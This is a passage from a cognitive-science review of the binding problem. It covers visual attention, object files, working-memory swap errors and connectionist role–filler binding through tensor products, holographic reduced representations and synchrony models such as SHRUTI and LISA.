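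This is a severe limit compared with synchrony. With six objects that all differ in colour and shape, selecting one leaves 5! = 120 possible pairings among the rest, so 6.9 of the original 9.5 bits are still missing. Five synchrony windows would leave only 1 bit missing. To settle all the pairings by rate enhancement, the observer has to select five objects in turn and remember the results, and the sixth follows by elimination. At 100 to 300 ms per object, that takes 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

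Yet someone who looks at a crowded table seems to see many coloured objects at once. Roelfsema allows any number of base groupings to exist alongside the one incremental group, so familiar conjunctions such as a yellow banana don't have to be bound one at a time. Early visual areas also represent features at different places separately. This helps less with a blue cup beside a red book, because the pairing is arbitrary and a person's report of it depends on a later stage. For such objects, the account implies that people either remember pairings from a moment ago or have bound fewer of them than they think. The second possibility is credible because people report illusory conjunctions with confidence.

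Roelfsema also cites the difficulty of doing two tasks at once as evidence. When two stimuli appear in quick succession and each requires its own response, the brain can carry out the early processing of both at the same time, but the later stages for the second have to wait. A system with several synchrony channels might avoid this delay. However, the delay could arise in choosing or preparing a response, after binding is complete, so it is weak evidence about how binding works.

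### Cause or accompaniment

Attention raises firing rates in most and perhaps all cortical regions, so higher rates could plausibly mark which features belong to the same object. But rates would rise whenever people attend to an object, even if some other process bound its features and the higher rates only improved the signal.

Almost all the direct evidence also concerns segmentation. Curve tracing, textured figures and the growth-cone experiments test which places belong to one object, not which of two objects is red. A more direct test would be to show an animal a red square and a blue circle and artificially raise the firing of the neurons for red and circle. If enhancement binds features, the animal should report a red circle. Moore and Armstrong did part of this when they stimulated the frontal eye fields and found that V4 neurons responding to an object at the corresponding place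 fired more, but that result concerns attention and doesn't show which features the animal paired.

The theory also has to explain how the enhancement spreads from the neurons for one feature of an object to the neurons for its other features, and Roelfsema acknowledges that nobody yet knows which connections are responsible. The enhancement also doesn't always seem to reach every feature. Rangelov and Zeki's participants could register the colour of a single attended bar but miss its orientation, which should be uncommon if selecting an object raises the activity for all its features.

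### A network that learns to select objects

Salehi and colleagues asked whether such effects would emerge in a network trained on ordinary visual tasks. One pathway in their network extracts features from the image. A second pathway runs back from the top and combines those features with information about the task to produce attention maps. At the next step, the network multiplies the features by these maps, so a value above 1 strengthens a unit's response and a value below 1 weakens it. The maps are uniform at the first step. They trained the network to name the right object, to mark which pixels belonged to it, or to do both.

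One network learned seven tasks with handwritten digits, including following a moving digit among others and finding the digit that differed from the rest. In another task, an arrow pointed at one of eight digits and the network had to name that digit. Although training provided only the correct name, the network attended first to the arrow and then to the digit.

In a separate version of the curve-tracing task, a cue marked one of two curves and the network had to choose the dot at the end of that curve. Units in its first layer responded more strongly to a curve when it was the target than when it was the distractor. An index of this difference had a median of 0.43, compared with 0.27 for V1 neurons in macaques. In later layers, attention scaled up the units' responses without changing the orientations they preferred, as it does in V4.

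Salehi and colleagues regard these results as consistent with binding by rate enhancement. The results show that multiplying activity is enough to select objects in many kinds of task, but they are not independent evidence that the brain binds this way. The attention pathway was built to control the features by multiplication, and the units have no pulses that could synchronise. Training also used exact outlines of objects, which animals do not receive, and backpropagation through time, a learning method for which there is no direct evidence in the brain.

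The network also handled several objects in turn. When shown one to three digits, it attended to each for two steps and named them all correctly 95% of the time. This required a training penalty for returning to a digit, and a recurrent layer that served as working memory for the digits the network had already attended to.

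## Keeping features with the right object over time and in memory

Attention and raised firing rates bind the features of one object at a time, so a person who has just worked out that the square is red has to remember that pairing while attending to the circle. By then the square may have moved, changed colour or gone out of sight.

### Object files

In 1992, Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs proposed that the visual system opens a temporary record, which they called an object file, for each object. The file collects the object's features and stays with the object as it moves or changes. Someone who takes a distant speck for a bird and then for a plane still sees it as the same object, so the file can't depend on any particular feature.

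Their experiments tested this with letters that appeared briefly inside boxes. In a typical version, an S appeared in one box and a P in another, the letters vanished, and the empty boxes moved. A single letter then appeared in one of the boxes, and participants named it as fast as they could. They named an S faster if it appeared in the box that had held the S than in the other box. They had seen an S in both cases, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. This object-specific preview benefit is small, typically about 10 to 40 ms. It didn't change when the preview lasted up to a second or when the gap before the final letter grew to 700 ms. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that a new letter triggers a review of the file that belongs to its box, and that a match speeds up naming.

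Noles, Scholl and Mitroff (2005), in *The persistence of object file representations*, place object files between early sensory processing and recognition. At this level the visual system has to match current objects to earlier ones. Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009) use the example of traffic. If only one white, boxy car is in view, its appearance is enough to identify it a moment later, but if there are several, an observer has to rely on where each one was and how it was moving. Most researchers have concluded that position and motion determine these matches over brief interruptions. In 2007, Mitroff and Alvarez found preview benefits for objects linked by a continuous path but not for those linked only by surface features such as colour. However, *Features, as well as space and time, guide object persistence* (2010) reports that an abrupt change in an object's features can disrupt the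 benefit even when its path is continuous.

The preview benefit doesn't always match what people see. In *The relationship between object files and conscious perception*, Mitroff, Scholl and Wynn (2005) showed observers two identical objects that moved towards each other, met and moved apart, so they could have either bounced off or streamed past each other. Even when observers nearly always saw the objects stream past, the preview benefit followed them as if they had bounced. Object files may therefore influence recognition without determining which path a person consciously sees each object take.

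### Following identical objects

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed an even simpler link to an object, the visual index. Like a finger resting on a moving object, an index lets the visual system return to the object without storing its colour, shape or even position. Haladjian's *Object-specific priming benefit enhanced during explicit multiple object tracking* describes indexes as pointers that can connect an object to its object file, and reports a larger preview benefit when people deliberately track the objects.

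Pylyshyn and Storm introduced the standard test, multiple-object tracking, in 1988. Several identical items appear on a screen, and some flash to mark them as targets. All the items then move unpredictably for several seconds, and the observer has to say which were the targets. Because the items look the same, only their continuous paths distinguish them. People can usually follow about four or five targets among ten items.

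Pylyshyn attributed this limit to a fixed number of indexes, but the limit varies with the display. Alvarez and Franconeri found in 2007 that people could follow up to eight slow-moving targets but only one at the highest speeds. Spacing also matters, because an observer may confuse a target with a neighbour when they pass close together. Franconeri and colleagues later argued that speed matters only because faster items have more of these close encounters in the same time. Holcombe and Chen disagreed because they had found speed limits even for widely separated items.

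People also lose track of which target is which before they lose the targets' positions. In 2004, Pylyshyn gave each target a number or another label at the start and asked for it at the end. Participants often knew that an item was a target but not which one. This is partly because labels must logically fail at least as often as positions. Confusing a target with a non-target causes both kinds of error, but participants who swap two targets that pass close together still pick out the right items and get only the labels wrong. Pylyshyn also found that participants confused targets with one another more often than with non-targets.

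The two tasks require different amounts of information. Picking out 4 targets from 10 items means choosing among 210 possible sets, which takes about 7.7 bits. Matching 4 labels to those targets means also choosing among 24 possible pairings, which takes about 4.6 more bits, as much as pairing 4 colours with 4 shapes. An index that only points to an object therefore leaves a binding problem unsolved, because the observer must also remember which label goes with which index.

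### Do conjunctions cost extra memory?

Working memory keeps a small amount of information available for a few seconds. If it stores whole objects, it should hold as many red vertical bars as plain red squares, and binding their features should take up no extra capacity. Luck and Vogel tested this in 1997. Participants saw a set of objects and, after a short delay, a second set that was either identical or changed in one feature. They detected changes equally well whether the objects varied in one feature or in four (colour, orientation, size and the presence of a gap). Performance fell once there were more than about four objects, so Luck and Vogel concluded that capacity depends on the number of objects.

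They also reported that objects with two colours were as easy to remember as objects with one. This result is crucial because separate stores for colour, orientation and size could explain the four-feature result without memory holding whole objects, but they could not explain how people remembered twice as many colours. *New perspectives on binding in visual working memory* (Schneegans and Bays, 2018) lists five later studies that failed to reproduce the two-colour result. People remembered two colours no better when they were combined in one object than when they were shown in separate objects. When Hardman and Cowan repeated the four-feature experiment in 2015, they found that extra kinds of feature did make objects harder to remember, although participants remembered more features in total.

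People still remember features better when they are spread over fewer objects. For example, they remember three coloured arrows better than three black arrows and three coloured discs, even though both displays have three colours and three orientations. In 2016, Wang and colleagues found that this benefit depended on whether location was relevant and informative in the task, which suggests that it comes from features sharing a location.

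None of these tests shows whether people remember the pairings. Wheeler and Treisman (2002) compared changes that introduced new features with changes that only exchanged features between objects, which people can't detect from memory for the separate features alone. Participants were worse at detecting exchanges than new features when the whole set reappeared at the test, but not when a single object appeared. They proposed that features have their own stores and that the pairings need a further store, which depends on attention and is therefore vulnerable when many objects appear at once.

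Later experiments haven't settled whether this further store exists. Some found that people were worse at detecting changes in pairings than changes in single features, even with a single test object, while Johnson, Hollingworth and Luck found that people detected exchanges as well as they detected changes in the harder of the two features. A new colour changes the average colour of the display but an exchange doesn't, so people may notice new colours without remembering any particular object.

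Pairings may also seem especially hard to remember because a person has to remember both features. If someone remembers an object's colour and its shape with probability 0.8 each, and the two are independent, they remember both only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Cowan and colleagues (2013) explained their change-detection results well with a model of this kind, which had no separate limit on pairings.

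The same arithmetic complicates evidence from patients. According to Schneegans and Bays, healthy ageing weakens memory in general but doesn't seem to weaken memory for pairings in particular. Alzheimer's disease does weaken memory for pairings in particular, even before symptoms appear in people who carry a mutation that causes it. But if the disease reduced memory for each feature from 90% to 70%, memory for pairs would fall from 81% to 49% with no damage specific to binding. Schneegans and Bays consider the evidence for a binding deficit in the disease strong, but the cause could be poorer attention while people form or retrieve the memories.

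Counting backwards during the delay in a memory task impairs memory for pairings of features, but no more than it impairs memory for the separate features. Demanding tasks that use spatial or object-based attention, such as tracking several moving objects or mentally rotating a shape, impair memory for pairings more than memory for separate features. Remembering which colour goes with which shape may therefore draw on the same processes as keeping track of where things are.

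### Separating swap errors from guesses

Change detection gives only a yes or no answer on each trial, so it can't show what went wrong. In cued recall, participants see several coloured objects, and after a delay a cue marks where one of them was. They then choose its colour from a continuous colour wheel. Choosing the colour of another object in the display is a swap error, the memory counterpart of an illusory conjunction.

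A response near another object's colour may also be a lucky guess. Bays, Catalao and Husain (2009) therefore modelled responses as a mixture of three kinds. As presented in *mixtur*, an article about a software package for analysing such experiments, the probability density of response *x* is

*p*(*x*) = *p*<sub>T</sub> *φ*(*x* − *t*) + (*p*<sub>N</sub>/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *φ*(*x* − *d*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *p*<sub>U</sub>/2π

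Here *t* is the colour of the target, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*n*</sub> are the colours of the *n* other objects, and all colours are angles on the wheel. The function *φ* is a bell-shaped curve around zero, which is narrower when memory is more precise. A response comes from the target with probability *p*<sub>T</sub>, from another object with probability *p*<sub>N</sub>, or from a guess with probability *p*<sub>U</sub>, and these probabilities add up to 1. A guess is equally likely to fall anywhere on the wheel.

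Suppose the target's colour is at 0° and two other objects have colours at 90° and 180°. Let *p*<sub>T</sub> be 0.7, *p*<sub>N</sub> 0.2 and *p*<sub>U</sub> 0.1, and suppose that 68% of responses based on memory fall within 20° of the remembered colour. In 1,000 trials, 200 responses come from the wrong object, 100 for each of the two, so about 68 fall within 20° of the colour at 90°. The 100 guesses spread over 360°, so about 100 × 40/360 = 11 of them fall in the same range. Of the roughly 79 responses there, 86% are swaps. Within 20° of 270°, where there was no object, there are only about 11 responses, all guesses.

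In a real experiment, the colours change from trial to trial, and a computer searches for the probabilities and the precision that make the set of responses most likely. *Internal but not external noise frees working memory resources* notes that swaps almost never happen with only two well-separated items, and matter more when there are many items or their locations are easy to confuse.

The formula describes errors without explaining them. It also treats every other object as equally likely to replace the target, but people mostly swap the target with objects that have a similar cue feature. When the cue is a location, for example, they mainly swap it with nearby objects.

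### Linking features through a shared location

Schneegans and Bays (2017), in *Neural Architecture for Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory*, explain this pattern with a population of simulated neurons that each respond to a combination of colour and location. A neuron's average response to an object is proportional to

(*γ*/*N*) *f*(colour) *g*(location)

where *f* and *g* are largest when the object has the neuron's preferred colour and location, *γ* sets the total activity and *N* is the number of objects. Doubling the number of objects halves the activity available for each, which makes the memories less precise. Random noise is then added to every neuron's activity.

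To answer a question such as "where was the red one?", the model estimates the colour and location of every remembered object from the noisy activity, then reports the estimated location of the object whose estimated colour is closest to the cue. Suppose the target is at 100° on the colour wheel and another object is at 120°, but noise shifts the estimates to 112° and 105°. With a cue of 100°, the model selects the second object and may report its location very accurately. A swap therefore needs no separate failure of binding, because the model can keep each colour with its location and still choose the wrong object when its colour estimates are wrong.

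In the first experiment, eight participants viewed six coloured discs for two seconds. After a one-second blank, they reported either the location of a given colour or the colour at a given location. When fitted to their responses, the model produced swaps on 50.5% of trials with a colour cue and 15.8% with a location cue. The rates differ in the model because its neurons are more sharply tuned to location than to colour. If swaps came from forgetting the pairings, the type of cue should make no difference. A single population of neurons accounted for responses to both cue types about as well as two separate populations with twice as many adjustable values.

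The second experiment tested how memory links two features when neither is a location. Another eight participants saw six coloured bars with different orientations. Given either the colour or the orientation of one bar, they reported its other feature and its location. Schneegans and Bays compared two models. In the direct model, some neurons respond to combinations of colour and orientation. In the spatial model, one population of neurons links colour to location and another links orientation to location, so a person given a colour must first find its location and then look up the orientation there.

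Both models reproduced how often people made errors of each size, but they made different predictions about which errors occur together. In the spatial model, someone who picks the wrong location will also report the orientation of the bar at that location. In the direct model, the two answers come from separate populations, so an error in one is little help in predicting the other.

| Cue | Correlation between location errors and errors in the other feature | Spatial model | Direct model |
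|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.016 |
| Colour | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.025 |

When participants chose the wrong bar's location, their other answer clustered around that bar's feature and showed no trace of the target's. This pattern held even when they reported the location second, so choosing a location on the screen did not cause it.

A single file for each object would also make these errors occur together. Schneegans and Bays reject that explanation because errors in colour and orientation were largely independent in earlier experiments that cued location and asked for both features. If the entries in an object file fade separately, a person could remember one feature and forget the other. But a person who opens the wrong file should report both features from it, and Bays, Wu and Husain found in 2011 that swaps in colour and orientation also occurred almost independently.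 The spatial model predicts this because a location cue gives direct access to two separate maps, and a person can pick the wrong place in one and the right place in the other.

The spatial model is consistent with Sereno and Han's finding that location was the best key for binding in their networks. It also avoids the combinatorial explosion, because each added kind of feature needs only one more population linked to location. But it gives each object its own copy of the population's activity, so the patterns for different objects never merge, which makes one part of the problem easier than it is for a brain. A related model by Matthey, Bays and Dayan adds all the patterns together in one population. It came close to people's rate of swaps when 85% of its neurons responded to combinations and 15% to single features, but it is too complex to fit to individual trials.

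Time and movement also raise difficulties. People can remember which features belonged together when several objects appear one after another in the same place, although they make more errors. Schneegans and Bays suggest that memory may move such objects to different internal locations, or use place and time together as the key. Hollingworth and Rasmussen (2010) showed colours inside squares and then moved the empty squares during the delay. Memory tied the colours mainly to their original places, but some of the link moved with the squares. A map of fixed locations explains the first result, and the object-file account predicts the second. Location also seems to matter less after longer delays, so the one-second blank in these experiments may exaggerate its importance.

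### Brain activity while people remember pairings

In *Neural mechanisms of feature binding in working memory*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used fMRI to look for brain activity specific to binding. Earlier studies had often compared memory for both colour and location with memory for colour alone, so any difference might have come from the extra feature. Cao and colleagues had 40 participants remember colour and location in both conditions. Participants saw three or six coloured discs for half a second, waited 6.5 seconds and judged whether a second display was different. In the binding condition, if the display changed, two discs had swapped colours. In the other condition, two discs had new colours or new locations.

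Participants were slower and less accurate in the binding condition, but overall activity didn't differ significantly between the conditions in any region. Cao and colleagues then divided the cortex into 200 regions and measured how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together. In the binding condition, eight regions belonged to more tightly connected local networks, and nine connections among seven of these regions were stronger. Many of the connections involved the somatomotor area, the insula and the prefrontal cortex. People with stronger connections between the somatomotor area and three of the other regions responded more slowly (correlations of 0.38 to 0.49), but the strength of these connections didn't predict how accurately people detected changes.

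Cao and colleagues interpret these regions as a workspace for binding, in which the somatomotor area may come first because its activity fluctuates fastest. They tried to rule out difficulty as the cause by comparing participants who did well in the binding condition with others who did poorly in the other condition, and found the same pattern. But the conditions also differed in that, when the second display appeared, participants had to check what was where to notice an exchange but not to notice a new colour. The somatomotor area also helps to control movement, and participants answered by pressing keys, so its link with slower responses may reflect a longer decision rather than the storage of pairings.

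Schneegans and Bays's model would predict this lack of a difference in overall activity. If memory stores every colour at a location, participants remembered the pairings in both conditions but needed to use them in only one.

### Binding without assigning features to objects

Object files bind features by attribution. They pick out a thing and assign properties to it, as the sentence "that object is red and square" does. Schneegans and Bays think that maps of features over space may make such files unnecessary for memory. In *Sensory Binding Without Sensory Individuals*, Quilty-Dunn accepts object files but denies that all binding in vision works through them. The paper defines binding by the minimum it must do, which is to distinguish scenes whose objects have exchanged features. Attribution is one way to do this, but the definition doesn't require it. For example, the phrase "red square"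 combines two properties without assigning them to any particular thing.

A photograph also distinguishes such scenes, but it doesn't have one part that stands for an object and others for its properties. Each patch of the photograph shows the colour, texture and position of a patch of the scene. Quilty-Dunn calls such representations holistic icons and proposes that they bind features by coordination. Each point of an icon has a value on several dimensions, such as hue, brightness, saturation, and horizontal and vertical position. Similarly, the point (3, 4) on a graph combines 3 on one axis with 4 on the other without assigning either value to the other.

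Quilty-Dunn's main evidence that vision uses such icons is an experiment by Mordkoff and Halterman (2008). Participants pressed a left or right key depending on a coloured shape in the middle of the screen and ignored the shapes on either side, called flankers. Some combinations of colour and shape in the flankers tended to appear when a particular key was correct. For example, yellow diamonds and blue circles might go with the left key, and yellow circles and blue diamonds with the right, so neither colour nor shape alone predicted the answer. These combinations never appeared as targets, so participants had not learned to press any key for them. They still responded better when the flankers' combination went with the correct key, which means that their visual systems had registered the combinations.

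In the ordinary version of the task, where the flankers' combinations have their own keys, combinations outside attention have no effect, as feature-integration theory predicts. Quilty-Dunn explains both results by suggesting that linking a combination to a key requires an object file, and therefore attention, while an icon can register the combination without attention.

The effect remained when Mordkoff and Halterman tried to keep participants from attending to the flankers. They mixed the two versions of the task, which made attending to the flankers less useful, and moved the informative flankers farther away, with other shapes in between. This makes it harder for a defender of object files to reply that participants paid some attention to the flankers.

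Even if the flankers received no attention, and binding can therefore happen without it, the result does not show that binding can happen without objects. The visual system may assign features to objects before attention selects any of them. In a review of object-based attention, Cavanagh and colleagues cite evidence from unconscious priming and from anaesthetised people and monkeys that vision processes its input before attention acts on it. Quilty-Dunn answers that people can judge the average of a feature over dozens of items, far more than they can follow or hold in object files, and that some experiments suggest they can also summarise combinations of features. But the limit of about four objects comes from tracking and memory tasks, and the visual system might briefly assign features to many more objects than it can keep track of.

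Another reply is that an icon attributes features to places instead of objects, a view like the one the philosopher Austen Clark holds. Quilty-Dunn objects that attribution runs in one direction. In the thought that bananas are yellow, yellow is attributed to bananas and not the reverse. Nothing in an icon makes the location the thing that has the colour, just as nothing in a graph makes a value on the horizontal axis the thing that has the value on the vertical axis.

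Because of this symmetry, a set of coordinates doesn't specify which object it has to match, whereas a thought that assigns red to a particular object is correct if that object is red. Quilty-Dunn acknowledges that coordination does not yet explain what makes a perception accurate, and suggests that an icon may be about whatever in the scene caused it.

Coordinates also can't track an object on their own. If a red square moves to the right and turns green, its point changes in both colour and position. The two points would be the same if the red square had disappeared and a different, green square had appeared. The preview benefit shows that the visual system keeps a record of which object is which, so icons could at most supplement object files.

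## Binding roles to fillers in language and reasoning

An object file can collect facts about one thing, such as John's height, but "John loves Mary" involves two people in different roles. If John's file recorded only that he loves someone, and Mary's only that someone loves her, the files would not show that she is the one he loves. The two files would be the same if John loved Sally and Bill loved Mary.

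Adding up the codes for a sentence's words doesn't record who does what to whom, just as adding up feature codes didn't record which color went with which shape for the red square and the blue circle. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" give the same total because order doesn't affect a sum, even if each word's code is a pattern of activity over many units.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

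In the 1980s, connectionists proposed networks of simple units as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that such networks could not explain thought unless they reproduced the structure of a symbol system. In written English, for example, the symbol "Mary" is literally part of "John loves Mary", and a rule can treat it differently depending on its place in the sentence.

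They considered a simple repair, in which each person has a separate unit for each role. "John loves Mary" then activates units for John-as-agent, loving and Mary-as-patient, while "Mary loves John" activates a different set. The difficulty returns with a second relation. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates six units: John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as patients, loving, and hating. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates the same six, as do two more sentences in which Bill loves and John hates. That makes four possibilities, the same number as for two objects with three kinds of feature.

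More specific units, such as one for John-as-lover-of-Mary, would remove the ambiguity but bring back the combinatorial explosion. With 1,000 people and 100 verbs, three-word sentences alone would need 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million units. Even these units would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

Fodor and Pylyshyn's best known argument concerns what they call systematicity. Native speakers who can say that John loves the girl can always say that the girl loves John, while someone who memorised a phrase book might know only the first sentence. The two argue that, likewise, anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other. A symbol system explains this, because both thoughts consist of the same parts in different places. If each thought were represented by its own unit with no parts, we would have no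 reason to expect someone who can think one to be able to think the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbol system, as a computer's circuits do. But then the symbols would explain thought, and the network would explain only how the brain implements them. To answer their challenge fully, a connectionist needed a network that represented structure and whose own workings also helped explain thought.

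### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a method that began as a response to this argument. Each filler and each role has its own vector, or list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, giving a grid called the tensor product. It then adds the grids for all the pairs in the sentence.

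Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the lover role be (1, 0) and the loved role (0, 1). In "John loves Mary", binding John to the lover role gives a grid with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Binding Mary to the loved role gives a grid with a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding the two grids gives one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). In "Mary loves John", the 1s are in the other two corners.

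| | "John loves Mary": lover | "John loves Mary": loved | "Mary loves John": lover | "Mary loves John": loved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the grid by a role's vector returns the filler, an operation called unbinding. To find the lover in "Mary loves John", we multiply the entries of each row by those of the lover role's vector, (1, 0), and add the products. The top row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0 and the bottom row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The result is (0, 1), the vector for Mary. Multiplying by (0, 1), the vector for the loved role, gives (1, 0), the vector for John.

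With vectors this simple, each cell of the grid is a unit for one person in one role, which is the code Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. Smolensky treats such codes as a special case. In general, the vectors can be patterns over many units, and similar roles can have similar patterns, so a network could apply what it learns about lovers to admirers. Fodor and Pylyshyn had complained that a unit for Mary-as-agent and one for Mary-as-patient have only the spelling of their labels in common. In a tensor product, both bindings contain the same vector for Mary, and the same operation recovers it from either role.

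Overlapping role vectors require one more step. Suppose the loved role is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). "John loves Mary" now has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by the lover role gives (1, 0.6), which is John mixed with some of Mary. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) gives exactly (1, 0), because that vector cancels the loved role. Every role has such a vector as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If each role vector has *m* numbers, at most *m* of them can be independent. With more roles than that, the fillers start to interfere with one another, but the code degrades gradually. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), unbinding can still be highly accurate in practice without independence.

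A network can hold more bindings than it can form at once. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky describes a network that binds one filler to one role at a time and accumulates the results in a shared set of units. Forming several bindings at once would require duplicate sets of filler and role units. Human vision may work similarly, with attention binding the features of one object at a time and visual memory holding several bound objects.

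### The cost, and the dispute over the reply

Binding a filler vector of *n* numbers to a role vector of *m* numbers requires a grid of *n* × *m* numbers. If each vector has 500 numbers, the grid has 250,000.

A network needs many more numbers to represent two relations at once. If it adds the grids for "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sally", the total is the same as for "John loves Sally" and "Bill loves Mary". The ambiguity disappears if the network multiplies the vectors for the relation, the agent and the patient together before adding, but with 500 numbers in each vector, this produces 125 million numbers. Each further level of nesting, as in "Sally knows that John loves Mary", multiplies the size again, so Smolensky suggested a fixed limit on depth to keep it manageable.

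Philosophers also disputed whether tensor products answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. In a symbol system, the parts of a sentence are physically present and cause what happens next. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) notes that in a tensor product with dense vectors, every number helps to encode the filler of every role. No separate piece of the activity therefore stands for Mary, and a critic can object that Mary is part of the representation only in the mathematician's description. But if the network operates on the recovered parts by rules, it seems to implement a symbol system, a possibility Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed from the start.

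Smolensky's answer is that a network can process the whole grid at once, satisfying many weak constraints in parallel, with no sequence of symbolic steps. It is less clear whether that explains systematicity. A network with vectors for John, Mary and both roles can represent either sentence, but the method doesn't explain why a mind would use such vectors for all its thoughts. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) observes that it has generally been unclear whether Smolensky's model and others like it meet the challenge. The mathematics still settles the narrower question about binding by showing that patterns of activity can record who loves whom without a unit for every sentence.

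### Codes of a fixed size

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, avoids the growing grid by compressing it. Circular convolution adds the products along the grid's diagonals, so two vectors of *n* numbers produce another vector of *n* numbers. For a role *c* and a filler *x*, the result is

*t*<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *c*<sub>*k*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*−*k*</sub>

where the subscripts wrap around from the end of the list to the start. With three numbers in each vector, the first entry is *c*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>, and the nine products of the grid become three sums. A related operation approximately undoes the convolution and returns the filler plus noise. It works when the vectors are long and their numbers are random, because the unwanted products then mostly cancel.

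Each additional pair in the sum adds noise, so the network needs a separate memory of all the possible items in which to look up the closest match. The vector itself holds only enough information to recognise the fillers, which is much less than it would take to reproduce them. Plate estimates that to store *k* pairs drawn from *m* possible items, with a probability *q* of at least one error, a vector needs about

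*n* = 4.5(*k* + 0.7) ln(*m*/(30*q*<sup>4</sup>))

numbers. With 1,024 items and one failure in a thousand attempts, three pairs need about 520 numbers and every further pair about 140 more. A full grid for vectors of 520 numbers would have about 270,000 entries.

Plate tried this with vectors of 512 numbers. To represent "Mark ate the fish", he added a vector for eating, the agent role convolved with Mark, and the object role convolved with the fish. Unbinding the agent gave a vector with a similarity of 0.62 to Mark, 0.47 to John and 0.41 to Paul, where identical items score about 1. John and Paul scored fairly high because all three vectors included features of people. "John saw the fish" had a similarity of 0.71 to "John saw Mark" but only 0.33 to "The fish saw John", even though that sentence contains the same items with their roles swapped.

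A whole sentence can also fill a role in another sentence, since its vector is no longer than a word's. In "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", unbinding the eater directly gave scores of 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for Paul, a small difference. It was slower but more reliable to retrieve the embedded sentence first, replace it with the clean version from memory, and then unbind the eater. One drawback of the fixed size is therefore extra time, because deeper structures need more of these intermediate steps.

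Other codes in this family use different operations. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* describes a code in which multiplying by the role a second time undoes the binding. This works, for example, if vectors consist of 1s and −1s and the network multiplies them position by position, because any such vector multiplied by itself gives all 1s. The network can then recover the filler exactly from a single role-filler pair, but several pairs added together still interfere with one another.

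Plate points out that the same method applies to visual features. If the network convolves each object with a different vector before adding the results, the sum preserves which colour belongs to which shape. One mathematical operation would therefore suffice for both vision and language, but this is not evidence that the brain uses it for either.

### Roles and fillers that fire together

Other models bind roles to fillers by timing, as binding by synchrony links colours to shapes. *From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (Shastri and Ajjanagadde, 1993) describes SHRUTI, a network for the rapid inferences people make effortlessly while reading. *Neurally motivated constraints on the working memory capacity of a production system* (Shastri, 1992) illustrates it with the sentence "John gave Mary the book". The node for the giver fires together with the node for John, the recipient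 node with the Mary node, and the node for the given object with the book node. Each pair fires at its own point in a repeating cycle.

In SHRUTI, a rule is a set of connections between roles. The rule that someone who receives a thing owns it is encoded by connecting the recipient node to the owner node, and the given object to the owned object. Activity keeps its timing as it passes along these connections, so the owner node starts to fire in step with the node for Mary. Similar connections lead from owning a thing to being able to sell it. The network can thus infer that Mary can sell the book, even though no unit represented Mary as an owner beforehand. The time this takes depends on the number of steps in the inference, not on the number of rules the network stores. If each step took three cycles of 28 ms, four steps would take about a third of a second.

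The example contains seven bindings but only three phases, because Mary's phase also marks the recipient, the owner and the possible seller. The limit is therefore on the number of distinct entities. Shastri puts it at about ten, but he also estimates that a cycle lasts 28 ms and a window 6 ms, so fewer than five windows would fit in a cycle. Fitting ten would require windows of 2.8 ms.

SHRUTI also faces the problem of two relations that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. If John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally, a single lover node would have to fire in time with the nodes for both men, and a single loved node with those for both women, so the timing would not show who loves whom. The network therefore needs a separate copy of a relation's role nodes for each fact that uses it, and Shastri limits these copies to about three per relation. With a thousand relations, the network could in principle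 hold 3,000 facts at once, as long as they all involved the same few entities.

Hummel and Holyoak (1997) use synchrony in LISA, a model of how people draw analogies. In long-term memory, LISA has dedicated units for combinations such as John as lover. When a sentence such as "John loves Mary" enters working memory, the patterns for John and the lover role fire together, and the patterns for Mary and the loved role fire together at another moment. Because John's pattern is the same in every role, the model can compare John with whoever plays the corresponding role in another story. Hummel and Holyoak (2003) explain that relational inferences depend on the roles things play as well as their own properties.

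LISA gives each pair of role and filler its own phase, so the seven bindings in the example would need seven phases instead of three. With five windows in a cycle, it could hold two relations with two roles each, with one window left over. A longer argument would have to pass through working memory in pieces. This fits the everyday experience that complicated comparisons take effort, but any model with a small working memory would fit it too.

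Sougné tested the prediction more directly with a related model, in an experiment that varied how many groups of nodes had to fire in succession to represent a reasoning problem. The results appeared to support the prediction. But people also have to remember more when a problem needs more groups, so the difficulty could come from memory limits unrelated to timing.

Shastri took the cycle length and the window from recordings of visual cortex in cats, so the models face the same doubts as binding by synchrony in vision. A node for "owner" is also much further removed from anything researchers have recorded. The models show that timing could carry role bindings quickly enough for reading, but not that it does.

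### One problem or two?

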